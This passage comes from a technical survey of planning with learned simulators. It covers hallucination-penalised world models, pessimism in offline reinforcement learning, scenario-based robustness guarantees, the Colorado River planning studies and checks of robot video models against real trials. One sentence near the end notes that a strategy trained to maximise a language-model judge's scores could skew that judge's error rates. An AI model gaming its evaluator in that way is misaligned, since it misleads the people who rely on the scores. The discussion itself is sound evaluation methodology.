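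Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, which followed in September, build on WoVR but leave out the update with new data. They add a *hallucination score*, H, between 0 and 1, for each generated clip of eight frames. To train the network that predicts it, they generated clips for recorded actions and compared them with the recordings on four measures: visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The target is 1 minus the average of the four, each rescaled so that 1 is best. During the search there is no recording to compare with, so the network predicts the score from the clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the run. The score then scales the reward R:

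adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × R

With α = 0.3, a clip that shows success and has a score of 0.5 receives 0.85 instead of 1. An anchor to a reference strategy also limits the search.

People labelled 50 clips as good or bad, and a randomly chosen bad clip had a higher score than a good one 94% of the time. Using image quality alone, the figure was 31%, which is worse than guessing, because a false clip can be perfectly sharp. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the training target.

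The scaling has no effect when a group contains only one success. HaWMPO updates the strategy with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a common factor cancels. If seven of eight attempts earn nothing and the eighth is a false success, its advantage is the same at a reward of 0.7 as at a reward of 1. Suppose instead that two of the eight succeed, a believable one with a score of 0.1 and a doubtful one with 0.7. Without scaling, each has an advantage of 1.6. At α = 0.3, the believable one has 1.8 and the doubtful one 1.4, so the search still learns a good deal from the doubtful one. At α = 1, the advantages are 2.3 and 0.5.

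The table gives success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks, after 200 updates for the two trained strategies.

| Strategy | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the model | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Partial reproduction of WoVR | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

The middle row is the same system without the hallucination score. Adding the score raises the average by 2.8 points but lowers the result on Goal. These results do not show that HaWMPO is better than WoVR. Jiang and colleagues' own version without the update reached 75.4% on Spatial and 76.2% on Object, where the reproduction reached only 49.6%. Their full method averaged 80.8% over the three groups, though with more data and a different training schedule.

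The best α also varied, and was 0.3 for Spatial and Object but 1 for Goal, where it gave a 66.2% success rate. Chen and colleagues found these values by comparing success rates in LIBERO, so they, like the shop, needed the real environment (here a physics simulator) to set the restraint.

Chen and colleagues ran a small test on a real G1 robot, with 20 trials per strategy on each of two tasks. The original strategy succeeded in 27 of its 40 trials, the WoVR reproduction in 29 and HaWMPO in 32. They call the evidence preliminary, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

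### The dispute over pessimism

The case for pessimism is strongest when no new data can be collected, because nothing corrects the errors that the search exploits. The walking robot that collided or fell at low penalties is an example. Critics reply that penalties work for a different reason from the one their inventors gave, and that they rule out good strategies along with bad ones.

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties fell to zero. The strategies should have improved, but the score of a leading penalty method dropped by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. On one hopping task it fell from 106.6 to 17.2.

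Short rollouts caused the collapse. Suppose the recordings cover positions from 0 to 10 metres, a robot moves at most one metre per step, and every rollout starts from a recorded position and lasts five steps. The robot can reach 15 metres only on the last step. Training calculates the value at 14 metres from the value at 15, but no rollout continues from 15, so nothing corrects the value there. If that value starts too high, it raises the values of the positions leading up to it, and the search favours moving towards 15 metres. In a small test problem, Sims and colleagues prevented the collapse by supplying correct values at 0.4% of the states visited.

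Uncertainty is usually high far from the data, and so are these edge states, which means that a penalty on uncertainty keeps the search away from them by accident. Sims and colleagues propose a direct remedy. They train several value functions and use the lowest estimate for the next state:

target value = r + γ × lowest estimate for the next state

With the true dynamics, this method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. It is still pessimistic, but about values instead of predictions. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks. Where models are less accurate, the method may also need an uncertainty penalty. So the result weakens the usual explanation of why penalties work more than it weakens the case for caution.

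Ni and colleagues make the second point with two slot machines. The recordings cover only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the strategy always plays the first machine, however good the second may be. Their *Bayesian* alternative maximises the average return over all plausible models, whereas the adversarial method maximises the lowest return. The Bayesian strategy also takes past results into account, so it can try the second machine before choosing between them. Suppose it has 100 plays and uses the first ten to test the second machine. It wins about 90 times if that machine pays out 90% of the time and about 46 times if it pays out 10% of the time, compared with about 50 wins from playing only the first machine.

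This argument assumes that the strategy is allowed to experiment in use and that a bad experiment does little harm. That is reasonable for a shop trying a price for a week, but with a patient's dose or a robot near people, the first failure may do too much harm. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

Their full method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models and uses one of them for each rollout, without a penalty. It ends a rollout when the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found on the recorded data. A value function then estimates the rest of the return, so the cut is not treated as a failure, as it is in MOReL. Most rollouts are long, often 64 to 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, the final value estimate is discounted to 95% of its size after five steps and to 13% after 200, so an inflated estimate does much less damage in a long rollout. Without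 a penalty, stopping early makes the search depend on this estimate, which is the part of the return most often too high. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold so that rollouts ended sooner, the average score on the running and hopping tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Running and hopping, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
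| Handling a pen, door or hammer | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(In the last two rows, the comparison is with the best cautious method that uses a model.)

NEUBAY trails in every row, though it has the highest score on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It does best where the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied. It is among the best methods on only three of the 15 datasets with middling behaviour and narrow coverage. The claim that Bayesian methods generally do better therefore does not hold on these benchmarks.

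Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a fairer comparison because nothing else changes. On the running and hopping tasks, a small penalty barely changed the average score and a large one lowered it. But the effect varied widely between datasets. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the maze tasks where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The datasets that gained needed penalties of different sizes.

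Neither side has shown how to choose the settings without real trials. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY by running its strategies in the true environment, and say this is common practice for the methods they compare it with. A team that cannot collect new data cannot do this, so the published scores are probably better than that team would get.

If a team can run a few real trials, it can start with a strong penalty and relax it. In the shop example, the price starts at 12 with λ = 52 and rises by 1 each time λ is lowered by 4. Revenue first falls short of the prediction at λ = 36, when the price is 16, so the shop returns λ to 40.

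## Testing a strategy across many scenarios

Penalties and anchors keep a search near its data, but the search still takes place in one simulated world. That world has fixed values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as a shop's demand next week or the friction of each table a robot will work on. Simulating a strategy under many scenarios, each with different values, shows how much its return depends on them. If different strategies do well in different scenarios, the user then needs a rule for choosing between them.

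### Where scenarios come from

The simplest method is to give each uncertain number a range, draw a value for each at random, and simulate the strategy with those values. The draws should preserve any correlations between these numbers. If a shop draws demand and its supplier's prices independently, it will rarely simulate a week in which both are unfavourable, although a recession could easily produce one.

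*Domain randomisation* applies this method to training. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws new physical properties, such as the weight of a cup, the friction of its surface and the delay in the robot's motors, and often new lighting, textures and camera positions. The strategy has to work for most of these draws, in the hope that it will also work in the real world if real conditions resemble one of them. Ranges that are too narrow exclude real conditions, but if they are too wide, the strategy performs poorly everywhere, because a grip firm enough for an oily steel cup crushes a paper one. A strategy with a memory can partly avoid the problem with wide ranges by estimating weight and friction from the first moments of contact.

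World Labs combines domain randomisation with a learned model. It simulates variants of a task that differ in object arrangement, clutter, physics, robot state and camera viewpoint. The company reports that strategies trained only in these variants worked on several kinds of real robot, though it is describing its own product.

Random draws seldom include the rare combinations that do the most damage. *Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) describes a method that searches for them. It alternates between finding the best decision for the current scenarios and drawing new ones from a learned model, steered towards those in which that decision performs worst. Each new scenario gets a weight that corrects for the steering. If 1% of years in the model have floods but half of the steered draws do, each flood year counts as 0.01/0.5, or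 one fiftieth, of a scenario.

Without these weights, the share of failures in a steered set greatly overstates how often the strategy will fail in use. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction, recommending a distribution of plausible scenarios for planning and a separate, harsher one for testing robustness.

### Four rules that disagree

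Suppose the shop buys a perishable product at 4 a unit, sells it at 10, and throws away whatever is left at the end of the week. It has to order 40, 80 or 120 units before it knows demand. The table gives the profit in four scenarios, which the shop considers equally likely.

| Order | Demand 40 | Demand 100 | Demand 120 | Demand 140 | Average | Worst | Average of worst two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
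| 40 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| 80 | 80 | 480 | 480 | 480 | 380 | 80 | 280 | 240 |
| 120 | −80 | 520 | 720 | 720 | 470 | −80 | 220 | 320 |

*Regret* is the gap between a strategy's result in a scenario and the best result that any available strategy achieves there. At a demand of 140, for example, ordering 80 units earns 480 and ordering 120 earns 720, so ordering 80 has a regret of 240.

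Ordering 120 has the best average, and ordering 40 has the best worst case. Ordering 80 has the smallest maximum regret and the best average over the worst two scenarios. With many scenarios, this last rule usually averages the worst 5% or so, and people in finance call that average *conditional value at risk*.

Maximising the average suits a decision that recurs often and whose losses the business can absorb. Over 50 weeks, ordering 120 earns about 4,500 more than ordering 80. The worst-case rule suits a business that one bad week would ruin, but it takes no account of how likely that week is. It would still lead to an order of 40 if a demand of 40 had a one-in-a-million chance. Averaging the worst few per cent of results avoids this problem, but the estimate uses few simulations. The worst 5% of 200 equally likely scenarios is only ten, so a search that compares many strategies on this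 measure is especially prone to the optimizer's curse.

Another weakness of regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose the supplier also offers 140 units. That order would earn 840 at a demand of 140, which raises the largest regret of ordering 80 from 240 to 360. The largest regret of ordering 120 is still 320, and that of ordering 140 is 400. Adding the 140-unit option therefore changes the shop's order from 80 to 120, even though the shop doesn't order 140.

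### Planning for the worst case

*Robust optimisation* builds the worst-case rule into the search by looking for the best strategy that meets its requirements for every value in a stated range. When the range contains infinitely many values, this can be very hard to compute, even if the problem would be easy for any single value. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, sum this up as "convex is easy, robust convex is difficult". Roughly, a convex problem has no false peaks where a search can get stuck.

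A *robust Markov decision process* applies the same idea to decisions over many steps. (A Markov decision process is a problem with states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one, and the value of a state is

highest, over all actions, of [reward + γ × lowest expected value of the next state]

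where "lowest" covers all the probabilities in the range. Take a machine that earns 1 per step at full speed and 0.6 at low speed until it breaks down. At full speed, the engineer estimates a 1% chance of a breakdown per step but cannot rule out 3%. At low speed the estimate is 0.5% and the upper limit is 1%. With γ = 0.99, the estimates give values of about 50 at full speed and 40 at low speed. The upper limits give 25 and 30, so the robust plan is to run the machine slowly. Like the adversarial model in training, this method can be too pessimistic if it assumes the worst separately at every step.

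*Distributionally robust optimisation* is less severe. It maximises the average return under the worst probability distribution within a set distance of an estimated one. Brenner and Amin measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that includes an event the estimate gives zero probability. If the estimate is the record of past events, the worst case can therefore contain only events from that record. They instead use a learned model as the estimate, which can also generate events missing from the record. On a stocking problem with several products and a power-grid expansion problem, this lowered costs when conditions changed and left them about the same when they did not. These results depended on records being scarce and on the model having learned a structure that extended beyond them.

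### How many scenarios are enough

The *scenario approach* requires a strategy to work in N randomly drawn scenarios instead of in every possible scenario. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti derived how often such a strategy can be expected to fail in new scenarios.

With one decision variable, the result is easy to derive. Suppose the shop sets its stock to the highest demand in N randomly chosen weeks, the smallest amount that would have met demand in all of them. This stock will fall short in more than 1% of new weeks only if none of the N weeks was among the busiest 1%, which has probability 0.99ᴺ. At N = 299, this is 4.95%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that its stock will fall short in at most 1% of new weeks, without knowing the distribution of demand.

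For d decision variables, let ε be the acceptable share of failures and let C(N, i) be the number of ways to pick i items out of N. The probability that the true share of failures exceeds ε is at most

the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

The number of variables, d, matters because at most d scenarios determine the solution. Deleting all the others would not change it, so they serve as a test that the strategy has passed. More variables give the search more freedom to fit particular scenarios, so it needs more scenarios to compensate.

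Campi and colleagues also give a simpler standard bound. If β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is false, it is enough to have

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

For ten variables, a 1% failure rate and 95% confidence, this is 200 × (3.00 + 10), or 2,600 scenarios. The table compares this number with the result of the exact formula at the same settings.

| Decision variables | Scenarios by the exact formula | Scenarios by the standard bound |
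|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 800 |
| 2 | 473 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,568 | 2,600 |

With ten variables and an allowed failure rate of 1%, Campi and Garatti's formula requires 2,942 scenarios for 99.999% confidence, less than twice as many as for 95%. Lowering the allowed failure rate to 0.1% has a much larger effect, requiring about ten times as many scenarios.

In newer versions of the theory, the guarantee depends on the solution found. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that solves the problem, finds how many scenarios the solution depends on, and uses that number to calculate the limit on failures. A strategy with ten variables that depends on only three scenarios gets a better guarantee than one that depends on ten. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends this to requirements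 that played no part in the design. For example, an engineer who designed a controller to be stable can use the same scenarios to calculate an upper limit on the chance that it lacks a safety margin.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The formula for d variables requires a convex problem. In particular, if two strategies both meet the requirement in a given scenario, every blend of them must meet it too. Stock levels often satisfy this condition, but neural network weights do not, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one.

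For non-convex problems, the newer theory can still give a guarantee, but it is hard to identify the scenarios the solution depends on. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out that these can include scenarios the strategy passes with room to spare. Such a scenario may have ruled out a completely different strategy that would otherwise have been chosen.

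A team with a neural-network strategy can avoid the problem by testing the finished strategy on new scenarios. If it passes all 299, the team can again be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of cases, however many weights it has. The same conclusion holds if it fails at most nine of 1,568 scenarios. Both results apply only to a single strategy chosen before the test. If a team tests 20 strategies on 299 new scenarios each, and every strategy has a true failure rate just over 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all of its scenarios.

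The scenarios must also be independent draws from the distribution that the strategy will encounter in use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise, using a related statistical method on recorded traffic. A safety margin set to cover 90% of road users driving straight ahead covered only 66.9% of those turning. Allowing in advance for a shift of up to 8 metres raised coverage to 92%, but widened the margin from 20 to 31 metres.

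Someone has to choose that allowance. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that it is extremely hard to prove anything about a strategy after deployment without assuming a link between the old distribution and the new one. The strategy may itself cause the shift, for example when a competitor reacts to the shop's new price. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) therefore redraws the scenarios under each new strategy and solves the problem again. Its guarantee for a single round covers only the conditions the previous strategy created.

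### Robust decision making

Often nobody can supply a distribution at all. Researchers speak of *deep uncertainty* when the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. *Robust decision making*, developed largely at the research organisation RAND, is a procedure for such cases. RAND lists five steps, which planners repeat as often as they need:

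1. Frame the decision: the goals, the available strategies and the uncertain facts.
2. Simulate each strategy across many futures.
3. Find the conditions under which each strategy fails.
4. Compare what the strategies gain and lose against one another.
5. Add new strategies and new futures, and start again.

The third step often uses *scenario discovery*, in which an algorithm looks for a short description of the futures in which a strategy fails. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find that 180 futures combine a fall in river flow of more than 10% with a rise in demand of more than 5%, and that the plan fails in 150 of them. This description covers 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that fit it. A narrower description would raise the 83% and usually lower the 75%. Planners can then monitor flow and demand, or design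 a strategy for that combination.

Analysts consider the scenarios' probabilities last, if at all. In the stocking example, suppose the three busier scenarios are equally likely. Ordering 120 then has the best average when the probability of a demand of 40 is below 52%. Ordering 80 is best between 52% and 60%, and ordering 40 is best above 60%. People who disagree about whether that probability is 10% or 40% can therefore still agree to order 120.

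### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to more than 40 million people and about 5.5 million acres of farmland, according to ColoradoBiz. In January 2012, RAND joined a study of the river's future. The team combined management options into portfolios, tested the portfolios across thousands of possible futures and identified the conditions in which the river could not meet its delivery targets, according to a RAND summary reposted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013).

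The Bureau of Reclamation, the US agency that runs the river's main dams, has used a similar analysis to compare operating rules for the years after 2026. How well each set of rules performs depends mainly on future flow. The analysis assigns no probabilities to future flows. In an appendix to its draft environmental impact statement, the agency explains that it expects a drier river but does not know how much drier or how soon, and that scientists do not agree on how to assign probabilities.

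According to RiverWare, whose software runs the river model, analysts simulated each alternative for the final statement on 400 possible sequences of future streamflow, called traces. Slides from CWEMF (2024), a Californian forum for water modellers, show that planners made one set of traces by sampling from 112 climate-model projections, using patterns from the paleo record of flows before measurements began. They then selected traces that differed as much as possible from one another.

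The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes robustness from vulnerability. Robustness is how well a set of rules meets goals, such as keeping a reservoir above a certain level, across a broad range of flows. Vulnerability describes which flows are likely to make the rules miss those goals. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026) compares five alternatives and reports that even large and unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise storage if the future is critically dry. A ranking of the alternatives would have hidden this, because one of them would rank first even if they all failed.

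A robustness score depends on which traces the modellers choose, so it is not a probability, even when it is expressed as a percentage. Suppose plan A keeps a reservoir above its target level in 300 of 400 traces and plan B does so in 280, giving scores of 75% and 70%. If the modellers then add 100 very dry traces, and A meets the target in 10 of them and B in 50, the scores become 62% and 66%. B now ranks above A, although the modellers have learned nothing new about the river. Leaving out explicit probabilities avoids claiming knowledge the modellers don't have, but their choice of traces still acts as a weighting.

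### Errors that every scenario shares

All 400 traces also run through the same model of the river and its reservoirs. If that model underestimated evaporation, it would do so in every simulation, and adding more traces would not reveal the error.

Extra scenarios, like extra rollouts, reduce only sampling error and add no evidence about whether the model's equations are right. Suppose a strategy's simulated return varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 100, and the equations overstate it by 50 in all of them. The 95% confidence interval around the average is about ±20 with 100 scenarios and about ±2 with 10,000. Both intervals centre on a figure that is about 50 too high, and the larger sample makes that figure look more certain.

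A cautious decision rule also fails to protect against an error that every scenario shares. The shop that sets a price from the line 100 − 2p might allow for changes in demand by drawing thousands of scenarios in which the first number lies between 95 and 105 and the second between 1.8 and 2.2. The least favourable line is 95 − 2.2p, so the worst-case rule recommends a price of about 21.6, which earns at least 1,026 in every scenario. The real revenue at that price is about 88, because customers leave quickly above 15. None of the scenarios includes this drop, because they all assume a straight line. The price would also pass a test on 299 new scenarios from the same model, which would share that assumption.

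Domain randomisation is also limited to what the simulator can represent. If a simulator treats every object as rigid, a robot trained in it never encounters a sagging bag, however much weight and friction vary. A learned generator may produce more surprising scenarios, but it builds them from patterns in its training data. Brenner and Amin found that their learned model's advantage faded as real conditions departed from the structure it had learned.

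### Models that are wrong in different ways

One remedy is to include models with different equations. Suppose the shop adds a second demand model, in which a competitor attracts customers once the price passes 12, and each further increase of 1 reduces demand by 10 units instead of 2. This model is also wrong, since the real change comes at 15. With both models, the worst-case rule keeps the price at 12. Minimising the maximum regret gives a price of 14.85, at which the shop earns at most about 206 less than it would at the best price in either model. In reality it would earn 1,044 at that price, close to the maximum of 1,050. It is luck that the price is so near the best one, but the second model could steer the shop away from 25 without being accurate, as long as somebody at the shop thought to include a competitor.

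Each extra model takes work to build and check, and there is seldom an agreed way to weight the results. The shop's worst-case price also shows that one gloomy model can decide everything. Models that look different may still share errors, because their builders used the same data or the same textbook. If each model's error has the same standard deviation and any two errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), averaging M models leaves

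√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

of the original error. Five models with unrelated errors leave 45% of it, but at a correlation of 0.8 they leave 92%.

Past surprises are another source of scenarios. A robotics team can recreate every failure its robots have had, and a trading firm can replay days on which prices moved in ways its models had ruled out. These scenarios reflect mechanisms that nobody had modelled, including some that nobody yet understands. A team can also test its other scenarios by removing a past surprise from its data, generating the scenarios again and checking whether any of them resembles what happened.

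Historical crises are too few to give reliable probabilities. If a new strategy would have led to different decisions from those made at the time, the team also needs a model to work out the consequences, so the test is again subject to the model's errors. A search can also tune a strategy to the crises it includes without preparing it for new ones, so the team should keep some crises out of the search and use them only for the final test.

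## Checking simulated results against real outcomes

Running more scenarios cannot expose an error that they all share, so a team eventually has to compare its simulated results with real outcomes. The table lists five ways to do this, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What the team compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on held-out data | One-step predictions with records that training did not use | Errors that build up over many steps |
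| Multi-step prediction | Whole simulated runs with recorded runs, using the recorded actions | Errors on actions that nobody recorded |
| Returns of existing strategies | Simulated and real returns of several strategies | Errors that only a new strategy would run into |
| Off-policy evaluation | The model's forecast for the new strategy with an estimate from logged decisions | Actions that the old strategy rarely or never took |
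| A real trial fixed in advance | The new strategy's real return with its forecast | Rare failures and later changes in conditions |

The shop's demand line made no errors on the weakest check, yet using it to set the price led to one at which nobody buys. Accurate short predictions do not guarantee accurate long ones either. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a video model on recordings of a robot arm pushing objects. Over the first stretch of video, a standard method had a visual error (LPIPS) of 0.055 and the paper's own method had 0.053. Further into the rollout, the errors were 0.106 and 0.077. A test of only the early frames would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

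The recordings in such a test should include failures. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested seven video models on 100 held-out demonstrations and 100 failed robot runs. Six of the seven, including the team's own model, HF-WM, had a larger visual error on the failures. HF-WM's error was 0.066 on the demonstrations and 0.098 on the failures. The failures came from separate recordings, so differences between the scenes may explain part of the gap.

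### Correlation, misordering and bias

If several strategies have already been used in reality, a team can simulate them all and compare the simulated results with the real ones. Robotics researchers usually report two or three scores for this comparison.

The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line when real results are plotted against predicted ones. It is

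r = sum of (real − average real) × (predicted − average predicted) / √(A × B)

where A is the sum of the squared differences between the real results and their average, and B is the same sum for the predicted results. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misorders strategies. A strategy's violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any other strategy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, or zero if there is none. MMRV is the average violation over all strategies. It lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

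*Mean bias* is the average of the predicted result minus the real one. A negative value means the simulator is too pessimistic on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside the other two measures for a video model of a surgical robot.

Take three strategies:

| Strategy | Real success rate | Predicted success rate | Predicted − real | Largest real gap to a misordered strategy |
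|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |

The real rates average 0.633 and the predicted rates average 0.583, so the mean bias is −0.05. The numerator of the correlation formula is 0.0267, A is 0.0467 and B is 0.0217, so r is 0.0267/0.0318, or 0.84. MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or 0.067.

The simulator ranks strategies A and B in the wrong order, even though all three scores look respectable. A team choosing among all three strategies would still correctly pick C, but a team choosing only between A and B would pick the worse one and lose 10 points of real success.

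Each score can also miss some errors. If the simulator predicted success rates of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, half the real rates, the correlation would be 1 and MMRV would be 0, although the simulator would understate success by 32 percentage points on average. Mean bias can be zero when large errors cancel. MMRV cannot exceed the real gap between the best and worst strategies, so if all the real rates lie within 5 percentage points of each other, even a completely reversed ranking gives at most 0.05. The individual pairs of predicted and real rates are therefore worth publishing alongside the scores.

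### Robot strategies in a video model

Google DeepMind's robotics team reported one of the larger comparisons in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025). The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after a given series of movements. They tested eight versions of one robot strategy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They varied the object positions, backgrounds and wording of the instructions to create 80 test situations. People watched each eight-second video and marked it as a success or a failure. Over the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison.

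The simulator ranked the eight versions well, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low. It could help the team decide which version to develop further, but its predictions were not accurate enough to show how often that version would succeed.

They also tested situations unlike the training data. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first camera image, and the video model generated the rest. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest version, the simulator predicted that extra toys would harm performance least, a new background would harm it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would harm it most. The real trials matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, though over only a handful of conditions. The videos also suggested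 a cause, because the robot often went for a more familiar object nearby, such as a banana, when told to move a pink brush.

All the tested versions did badly on the unfamiliar objects, so they were hard to tell apart. Comparing strategies requires tasks that only some of them can do.

The team also used the same system for safety tests that would be dangerous to stage. They generated scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous instruction, used a language model to discard unsuitable ones, and watched what the strategy did in the rest. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. In another scene, it was told to close a laptop and did so even though a pair of scissors was lying on the keyboard. The real robot behaved the same way when the team set up both scenes with props.

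Simulation is better suited to finding faults like these than to proving that there are none. A team can check a suspected fault with one careful real test, so a false alarm does little harm. But if the video model cannot depict a danger, nobody will think to test for it. Choromanski and colleagues give examples rather than rates, and show one video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

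### Many rollouts and a language-model judge

Jeon and colleagues tested RoboWorld against RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several institutions run the same strategies on real robots of a common design. They took the starting images of real RoboArena runs and let eight publicly available strategies act inside their video model for 30 seconds at a time. The resulting 4,186 videos took about 100 hours to compute on a high-end graphics processor. The language model GPT-4o scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more videos.

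A simple verdict of success or failure would hide whether the strategy or the simulated video was at fault. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, the strategy has done nothing wrong. The judge therefore checks the wrist camera's view for such glitches and credits the strategy with the progress visible from the fixed cameras. This seems fair for ranking strategies, but a score of 3 out of 5 does not measure how often a real robot would finish the job.

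An earlier study, *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), had less favourable results for video models. The team ran each of four strategies 20 times in each of six real scenes and compared several ways of predicting the outcomes. One was Ctrl-World, the open video model that other teams have used as a baseline. It often showed objects changing or appearing wrongly when the gripper touched them, and it misranked the strategies, with an MMRV of 0.22. Ctrl-World also predicted success less accurately than DreamTrue in Li and colleagues' comparison.

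Two methods that use no video model also failed to predict how well strategies work in reality. A strategy's accuracy in reproducing recorded human actions was a poor predictor of its real success. On the simulated LIBERO tasks, nearly all the strategies scored between 90% and 95%, although some worked well in reality and others poorly.

PolaRiS combines a physics simulator with a realistic 3D reconstruction of the scene, built from a few minutes of video in less than an hour. Its correlation with real results averaged 0.9 across the six scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. But this depended on first giving every strategy extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without that training, the correlation was too low for a reliable ranking, because the strategies reacted to small visual differences such as missing shadows. Too much extra training also lowered the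 correlation.

Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, tested a similar system without any such training. Over seven tasks and five types of strategy, their simulator had an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. They report that this correlation is more than 0.59 higher than PolaRiS's under the same condition, which would leave PolaRiS at about 0.3. The same simulator's results can therefore correlate strongly or weakly with real outcomes, depending on how the strategies were prepared for it. A team that relies on a published correlation has to follow the whole procedure as well as use the same software.

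### Recorded actions played back in the model

The highest scores sometimes come from easier tests. Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM with six strategies from RoboArena and 90 real sessions in which all six had attempted the same task. They gave the model the first image and the actions that the real robot had carried out, then asked the language model GPT-5 whether the resulting video showed success. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. MMRV was 0.002 rather than zero because the model predicted a tie between two strategies whose real success rates differed by 0.011 (one success in 90). This gap counts once and is averaged over the six strategies.

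This test fed the model recorded actions instead of letting the strategies act inside it. The strategies had chosen those actions in response to real images, so the actions carry information about what really happened. If a robot misses a cup, goes back and closes its gripper again, the recorded movements reveal the miss before the model has predicted anything. The model's false images also cannot mislead the strategy, because the strategy never sees them. The result shows that HF-WM predicts the outcome of known actions well. To use this procedure on a new strategy, a team would first have to run the strategy on a real robot, which would already show them the outcome.

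In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) also played back recorded actions, for seven strategies in 65 sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.852. They calculated MMRV from places in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 6, instead of from success rates, so their figure of 0.571 can't be compared with the others.

They also tried a version of the model that received the robot's actions as numbers instead of as a drawing of the arm. Its correlation was slightly higher, at 0.867, but its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the strategies, was 0.643, lower than the main version's 0.750. Which version is better depends on whether the user needs success rates or a ranking.

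Wu and Gao checked their judge separately, which few such studies do in as much detail. They gave GPT-5 100 videos of real runs that people had already labelled. It recognised 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. If p is the true success rate, a judge with these error rates will report

0.66p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.56p

This judge gives a strategy that succeeds 80% of the time a score of 55%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time a score of 21%. Its scores rise linearly with the true success rate, so it would not lower the correlation, even though it shrinks a difference of 60 points to 34. Its two kinds of error cancel out at a true success rate of 23%, so weak strategies could get nearly correct scores.

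A team that knows a judge's error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true rate. A reported rate of 38% corresponds to a true rate of (0.38 − 0.10)/0.56, or 50%. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every strategy, which would not hold for a strategy trained to maximise the judge's scores.

### What a high correlation leaves open

These correlations are based on few strategies. The table gives 95% confidence intervals from the standard formula, which treats the strategies as a random sample from a normal distribution. This assumption is generous, since the researchers used whatever strategies were available.

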